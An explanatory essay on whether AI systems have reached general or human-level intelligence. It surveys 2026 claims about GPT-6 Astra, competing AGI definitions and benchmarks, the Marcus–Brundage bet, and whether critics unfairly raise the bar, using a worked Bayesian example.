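### Judging machines as we judge people

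*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes a more careful case. It starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people recognise clear cases without one. For example, a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at arithmetic. We can't observe other people's intelligence directly, so we infer it as the best explanation of how they talk and solve problems, and no single test settles the matter. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines in the same way.

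Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they considered:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that leading models had reached the expert level. Very few people reach the superhuman level, so it can't be required for general intelligence. Models have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, which is stronger evidence of depth but adds little for breadth.

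Chen and colleagues answer many objections by pointing to a person or an imaginary being that lacks the same ability. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Models don't set their own goals, but neither does an oracle that only answers questions. They invent facts, but people have false memories. They need far more practice than people do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year.

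Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, argued that the answer about bodies is inconsistent with the definition. If general intelligence means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, and controlling a body involves some of them, the alien may be intelligent without having general intelligence. Chen and colleagues could treat motor control as an exception, since the definition says "almost", but they would then have to say how many exceptions they allow.

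Will Conner raised a similar problem about goals. A generally intelligent system plausibly has to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. An oracle may well be intelligent without doing these things, but anyone who finds this requirement plausible will deny that its intelligence is general.

The chess example is a good reply if AGI means reaching a certain level of performance, but it fails against Chollet and ARC Prize, who define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. On invented facts, another commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually tell which answers are shaky, whereas a model's mistakes are much harder to predict.

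The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone is never enough to establish intelligence. He thinks a look-up table like Blockhead shows this, even though nobody could build one, so we also have to consider everything else we know about where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. We know that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing, so the same conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

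Maudlin is right about the evidence, but his argument doesn't show that models lack intelligence. It also applies less well to mathematics than to conversation, because training text is full of human replies for a model to imitate but contained no proof of the local smoothing conjecture.

Readers of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) discussed the related charge that models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between things they have seen. In February, one reader saw no reason to expect original proofs from models, but by autumn models were proving open conjectures. Another reader doubted that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation was still useful. The training data has so many dimensions, and so much empty space between examples, that almost any new input lies outside what the model has seen.

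A participant in the same discussion observed that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because written opinions leave out many of the real grounds for decisions. This gap in expertise hardly counts against the models' general intelligence, since law students are generally intelligent too.

The blog post *Turing cycles* instead questions whether "human-level intelligence" refers to a single thing. It describes this intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. On this view, Story's dispute with Chen and colleagues is about which abilities the term should cover, and both sides could agree about what the models can do.

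### OpenAI's "AGI era"

The claim got much more attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He was more direct in Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

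Days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He had a commercial interest in the claim, because Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Huang had also made the claim before, as TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* noted.

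AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman did say he was impressed by Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, including software that nobody has adapted for AI. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of that ability. According to a Chinese summary of the interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”* (卜), he also expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI. A survey could test this prediction about what people will call AGI without an agreed definition.

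In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated by the symbolic notes Astra kept while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and nobody knew. He expected Astra to do best where a program can check the result and to have many problems with open-ended work. Its results on Epoch AI's own tasks have since supported that prediction.

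Marcus also mentioned ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage bet on in 2024. They consider success on at least eight to be strong evidence of generality, and in early September Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded on any. One of the tasks is to turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Models did this for Fermat's Last Theorem the same month, so his count may already be out of date.

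Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Astra's poor results at counting objects in *HumanSightBench* support this prediction. Such failures count against calling Astra AGI under ARC Prize's practical criterion, which allows none, but they don't rule it out under Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to do only "almost all" tasks.

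Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks the public evidence can't establish AGI because there is no stable definition or measure of it. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, but what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions. If wages measure value, a fall in nurses' pay could bring AGI closer without any change in the machines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

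### Attempts to measure it

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to answer the question with a score, adapting tests designed for people to the ten abilities in their definition. The table shows how GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) scored out of ten on each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
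| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, ten of them for long-term memory storage. In a typical question in that category, a model has to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. GPT-5 also lost six points each for working memory and for retrieval, which includes not making up facts, so memory accounts for 22 of the 43 points.

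The zero for memory depends partly on what the scorer allows. Users can work around a model's lack of memory by putting old conversations into a long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another, and they expect the workaround to fail on tasks that require weeks of experience. Aguilera Briones objects that the definition lets the scorer choose the memory conditions, the weights and the way of combining the scores, although these choices can change the verdict.

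David Duffy, writing on Daily Nous, compared models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories. He did not think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Under the ten-part definition it does, because that definition requires the full range of a well-educated adult's abilities, a more demanding standard than Chen and colleagues apply.

Adding up the scores can also hide a severe weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares other ways of combining the ten scores, on the grounds that an extreme deficit in one ability usually impairs the whole. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together as fractions and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero because it scored zero for memory storage. A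 single point for memory storage would raise the geometric mean to 49%, but would raise the ordinary total only from 57% to 58%. The geometric mean therefore exaggerates the difference between no ability and a little.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) predicted that ordinary engineering would probably close the other gaps, but that lasting memory would require a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed no model newer than GPT-5.

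Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* rates a system's breadth and performance separately. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI would match the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and evaluating its own work, while an "expert" AGI would match the 90th percentile. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a model doesn't count as a competent translator just because it translates better than people who speak only one language. A 2025 update of the paper still rated the best models as "emerging", which is below "competent".

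Benjamin Todd agreed in early 2026 that models had not reached AGI. They were already superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. But he thought they were worse than almost anyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, dealing with people trying to scam them, or judging how reliable their own answers were. He also said they often failed at simple web navigation, though Astra's computer skills have since weakened that criticism. Some people reply that models have enough raw intelligence and only need better software around them. Todd answered that AGI has not been built if that software does not exist yet.

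AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950 and concluded that none is generally accepted. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Some other tests require a robot. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home.

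The comparison also shows why one system shouldn't be credited with another's abilities. Within days of the statements by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

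The same confusion affects a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. A single system has to do four things:

1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot award.
2. Do well on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics from images of the exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
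4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after a limited amount of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, counted the first three as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited each to a different model (the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd questions to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4), and the question requires one system to do everything. Developers also rarely disclose enough about their training data to show how many SAT exams it contains.

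The question was still open in 2026, and the median forecast was September 2027. Half of the forecasts fell between September 2026 and November 2029. The best current models could probably meet the first two criteria easily, so the date may depend partly on when someone runs all four tests under the right conditions.

### Where the best models stand

The table compares the main definitions and tests with the results available in late 2026.

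| Definition or test | What it demands | Best models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence on a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained the system for | Met since 2023, in their view |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Met, in their view |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not met; 41.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, with no measurement for the whole economy |
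| Patel | Complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | Not met; exact share not measured |
| ARC Prize | Learning as efficiently as people, with no tasks left that are easy for people and hard for AI | Met on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but not on tasks such as counting objects |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | Not measured; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Matching the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not measured; "emerging" in 2025 |
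| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten difficult tasks | None known to Marcus in early September; not measured since |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Four tests passed by one system | Not measured together |

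## Was it reasonable to raise the bar after each success?

Language models have passed Turing's 1950 game and the 2011 Winograd Schema Challenge. No model is known to meet either of two 2025 definitions of AGI, Patel's and the ten-part definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. To people who think AGI has arrived, these newer definitions look like an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

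In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with only unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as mere computation. The best-known version of this idea is a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, which Hofstadter quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

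These versions make different claims. People stopped thinking of software that reads printed text as AI when it became an ordinary office tool, but changing the label needn't mean they changed their minds about intelligence. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence itself, and if it were literally true, no machine could ever count as intelligent.

### Evidence beyond anecdotes

Stories about abandoned tests are weak evidence of a general tendency, because people rarely tell stories about the tests that critics kept. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a related effect in five studies with 5,111 people. According to Stanford GSB, about 800 people in the main experiment read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable traits of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes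 that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality.

Participants were randomly assigned an article, so the difference is good evidence that reading about AI changed their ratings. But the question was about being human, not about being intelligent, and someone can consistently believe that logic is a sign of intelligence and that personality matters more to being human. The result shows that people redraw the line between themselves and machines. That is a plausible motive for raising the bar, but the result doesn't show that they raise it. Santoro and Monin, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, also wondered whether people would eventually get used to AI's advances and stop reacting this way.

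*Moving the Goal Posts* looked for a similar effect in art, using Reddit discussions, Artnet reviews and an experiment. It found that the arrival of AI-made work changed the criteria people used to judge work by human artists, so these judges were at least changing the standard for people as well as AI.

The bar for AGI has also moved down. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then only of tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus complains about several later reductions, including a definition reportedly considered by OpenAI and Microsoft that equated AGI with $100 billion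 in profits. He points out that Apple's iPhone would have met that definition long ago.

### The case against raising it

Chen and colleagues object that a hypothesis can't be refuted if critics revise it each time machines succeed. Suppose a critic says that machines lack real intelligence because they can't play chess, then because they can't hold a conversation, then because they can't prove new theorems. Each claim implied a prediction that could be tested, and machines proved each prediction wrong. But no machine could refute the claim that something essential is always missing if the critic never says what it is.

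In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike in intelligence, or even superhuman. They probably would have, partly because everyone who could write a competent essay on any subject then could also learn an office job, and people would have assumed that the machine could too. Their verdict would therefore not be evidence that the assumption was true.

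Another complaint is that few people could pass the newest tests. Hardly anyone can solve FrontierMath's research-level problems, yet nobody concludes that everyone else lacks general intelligence. This is a good objection to making such a test a requirement for AGI, but not to using it as evidence of a particular skill.

### A test is a guess

Anyone who proposes a test of general intelligence is guessing that only something generally intelligent could pass it. If a machine passes and then fails at ordinary work, the failure is evidence about that guess as well as about the machine.

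Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that someone is 80% confident that any machine that passes a certain test is generally intelligent. A machine then passes it but fails at most ordinary jobs. If the belief is true, the probability of that outcome is 0.05 rather than zero, because poor software around the machine might be holding it back. If the belief is false, the probability is 0.6.

```
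belief true, machine fails most jobs:    0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
belief false, machine fails most jobs:   0.2 × 0.6  = 0.12

confidence afterwards:   0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25
```

Confidence in the test should fall from 80% to 25%, and staying at 80% would mean ignoring evidence. It is therefore correct to respond by asking for a better test.

The result depends heavily on the 0.05, and many disputes about AGI are over that probability. Someone who thinks a generally intelligent machine could easily lack the habits of a good employee might put it at 0.4, in which case confidence would fall only to 73% (0.32/0.44). Two people who see the same failures and reason equally well can therefore disagree about whether the test still means much.

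Now suppose that a newer machine passes the same test. Starting from 25%, this is how confidence should change, depending on how the newer machine does at work:

| Newer machine fails at | Probability if the belief is true | Probability if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary jobs | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3% |
| About half | 0.15 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Few | 0.80 | 0.15 | 64% |

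If another machine passed and failed at only a few jobs, confidence would rise from 64% to 90%. The average confidence across the three outcomes in the table, weighted by how likely each one is, is exactly the starting 25%, as it must be for any Bayesian update. Anyone whose confidence would fall after a failure must therefore let it rise after a success, and a critic who finds a new reason to discount every success is no longer updating on the evidence.

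How much confidence in the test should recover depends on why the failures shrank. If developers trained the newer machine on the jobs themselves, it might do them well even if the test were worthless. Raising the 0.15 in the last row to 0.5 to reflect this lowers the result from 64% to 35%. The newer machine would be just as useful, but its success would be mostly due to the training and only weak evidence for the test.

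Agents complete far more of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than they did in 2025, so anyone who came to doubt the older tests because models were poor at such work then should now trust those tests somewhat more. It is hard to say how much more, since developers were also working directly on professional tasks.

### Fair and unfair revisions

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos between changes to a theory that predict something new and changes that only explain what people have already seen. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding epicycles, small circles on top of larger ones, to fit the observed movements of the planets, but these additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory gave it, astronomers proposed an unseen planet to save the theory. They calculated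 where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there with a telescope.

A critic who raises the bar should state the new standard before the next result comes in. The reason for the change should be more than that machines can now meet the old standard. For example, the critic might object that the old test can be passed by memorising answers, which anyone can check. The critic should also apply the new standard to people and accept what it implies about them.

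A new requirement can be fair even if nobody had thought of it before. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a student who had made close friends online and never met them. During a class discussion about friendship with AI, the student realised that she or he had always assumed these friends would meet if one of them travelled nearby, and would have been hurt if a friend had come to town and not got in touch. The student had therefore been applying the requirement to people before the discussion of AI brought it to light.

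The essay considers the ARC-AGI series fair because each version sets out in advance what machines will have to do next. That is true, and ARC Prize does test its puzzles on people, but the comparison with Neptune is too generous. Astronomers predicted a planet nobody had seen, while a new test on which machines score badly shows only that someone has found another weakness. A closer parallel would be to predict that systems with low ARC scores will also be slow to learn new jobs, and then check.

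### The retreat from chess

It was fair to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue could do nothing else, and its method explained why. Shannon had published the basic method in 1950, so critics didn't invent that explanation to escape an awkward result. The same standard applies to people, since few would call someone's intelligence general if they could beat the world champion but couldn't say what checkmate was or learn any other game.

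The tests that some critics chose to replace chess were harder to defend. Hofstadter moved his guess to music and literature, but he could not show that a machine would need general intelligence to produce them, which had also been the weakness of his guess about chess. After chess, he had reason to be less confident in any single test.

Critics also had reason to revise their predictions of when machines would pass the next test. Many expected it to take a long time, and they were often wrong. A person can be right that a test is a poor sign of general intelligence and still be bad at predicting when machines will pass it.

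### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a standard three years ahead. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, shortened here:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies.
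3. Write biographies and obituaries of the standard of *The New York Times*, without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or a conversation with a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
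8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The seventh, eighth and ninth tasks allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges approved by both men decides the result. AI may adapt to each task using modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

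At odds of 10 to 1, Brundage would need to be at least 91% (20/22) sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking purely for the money. The odds are weaker evidence of his confidence than that figure suggests, because both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, and the winner only chooses where the loser's money goes. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage only a 17% chance.

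The list has the merit of being stated in advance. Its reasons also don't depend on recent results, since Marcus had drawn up most of the tasks in 2023 and 2024 and has been proposing the understanding of complex stories as a challenge since 2014. He and Brundage even lowered the bar in places. They left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, and made the mathematical task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the proofs may cite only results that are in existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics or can easily be derived from them.

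The problem with the bet's test is that almost every human being would fail it. By the bettors' own account, four of the ten tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. Three of the tasks require a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, and a winning system must manage at least one of them. One reader objected that such feats verge on superintelligence and told Marcus, "You probably got a good deal there".

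This objection doesn't apply to the bet as Marcus and Brundage wrote it. They agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that a system that did fewer would lack it. Anyone who draws that conclusion in 2028 will be holding machines to a standard that people don't meet.

Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. At the end of that year, he judged that none had, and that perhaps none had solved any. On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". He is a party to the bet, so his count does not replace the panel's.

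Later results have strengthened Brundage's case on some of the tasks. Models translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean that month, a much larger job than translating most papers would be, though it is one proof, not 20. The judges might also accept OpenAI's matrix multiplication result as the discovery if they count mathematics as science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November, after months of work with Claude, fits less well because the task allows little or no human involvement.

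The video-game task is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 very efficiently, but "almost any new video game" includes far more than those. In July 2026, before Astra's release, Mantell and Stewart reported that AI struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it.

The bet will also test Marcus's consistency. He says his standard hasn't moved since May 2023, when he defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. "Comparable" has no threshold, so it would be hard to tell if that standard moved, but the ten tasks would make a change easy to spot. If the judges find that AI can do eight of them and Marcus then says this was never strong evidence, he will have raised the bar unfairly.

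### Should people stop using the term?

Some writers think arguing over the bar is pointless because "AGI" no longer refers to anything definite. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, each AI system could do only one thing, such as filter spam, so a loose term for something far more general was enough. It also seemed possible that abilities would improve together, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a person, and that machines would therefore meet all the definitions at about the same time. Progress has instead been uneven, and Toner thinks today's models meet some definitions but fall well short of others.

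A commenter on *AGI is Here* makes the same point with an analogy. Asking "Which way is my house?" is useful when you are across the city, but not once you are in the living room.

Toner suggests naming the particular change one has in mind. Someone worried about runaway progress could ask when AI will do all AI research without people. Someone worried about jobs could ask when AI will be as adaptable as people, and someone worried about losing control could ask when it will no longer need people to supply its energy and chips. Whether an AI deserves moral consideration is a separate question.

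Others criticize the term more harshly. *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025) argues that AGI is impossible to define, though Togelius has written a book with the term as its title. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), call treating AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided". They argue that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over many years, not on a sudden breakthrough.

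Dropping the term "AGI" would not remove the interests behind it. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition also determines when a company can announce success, which can affect its valuation, contracts and regulation. He therefore wants every definition to come with a record of who wrote it, who benefits from it, who can verify claims under it and who may revise it. The same record would be useful for narrower milestones, since a company could rewrite those to suit itself just as easily.

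Even specific questions need thresholds. The standard "all AI research without people", for example, leaves open whether a person may choose the problems. Evaluators can still make progress on such questions. In September 2026, METR considered whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, and judged it unlikely. That judgment was more useful than any answer anyone could have given about whether the model was AGI.

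The main drawback of abandoning the term "AGI" is that people have already made predictions with it. When Adam Khoja's forecasts about the ten-part definition come due, for example, people will be able to check them only by using that definition, even if the term has fallen out of fashion.
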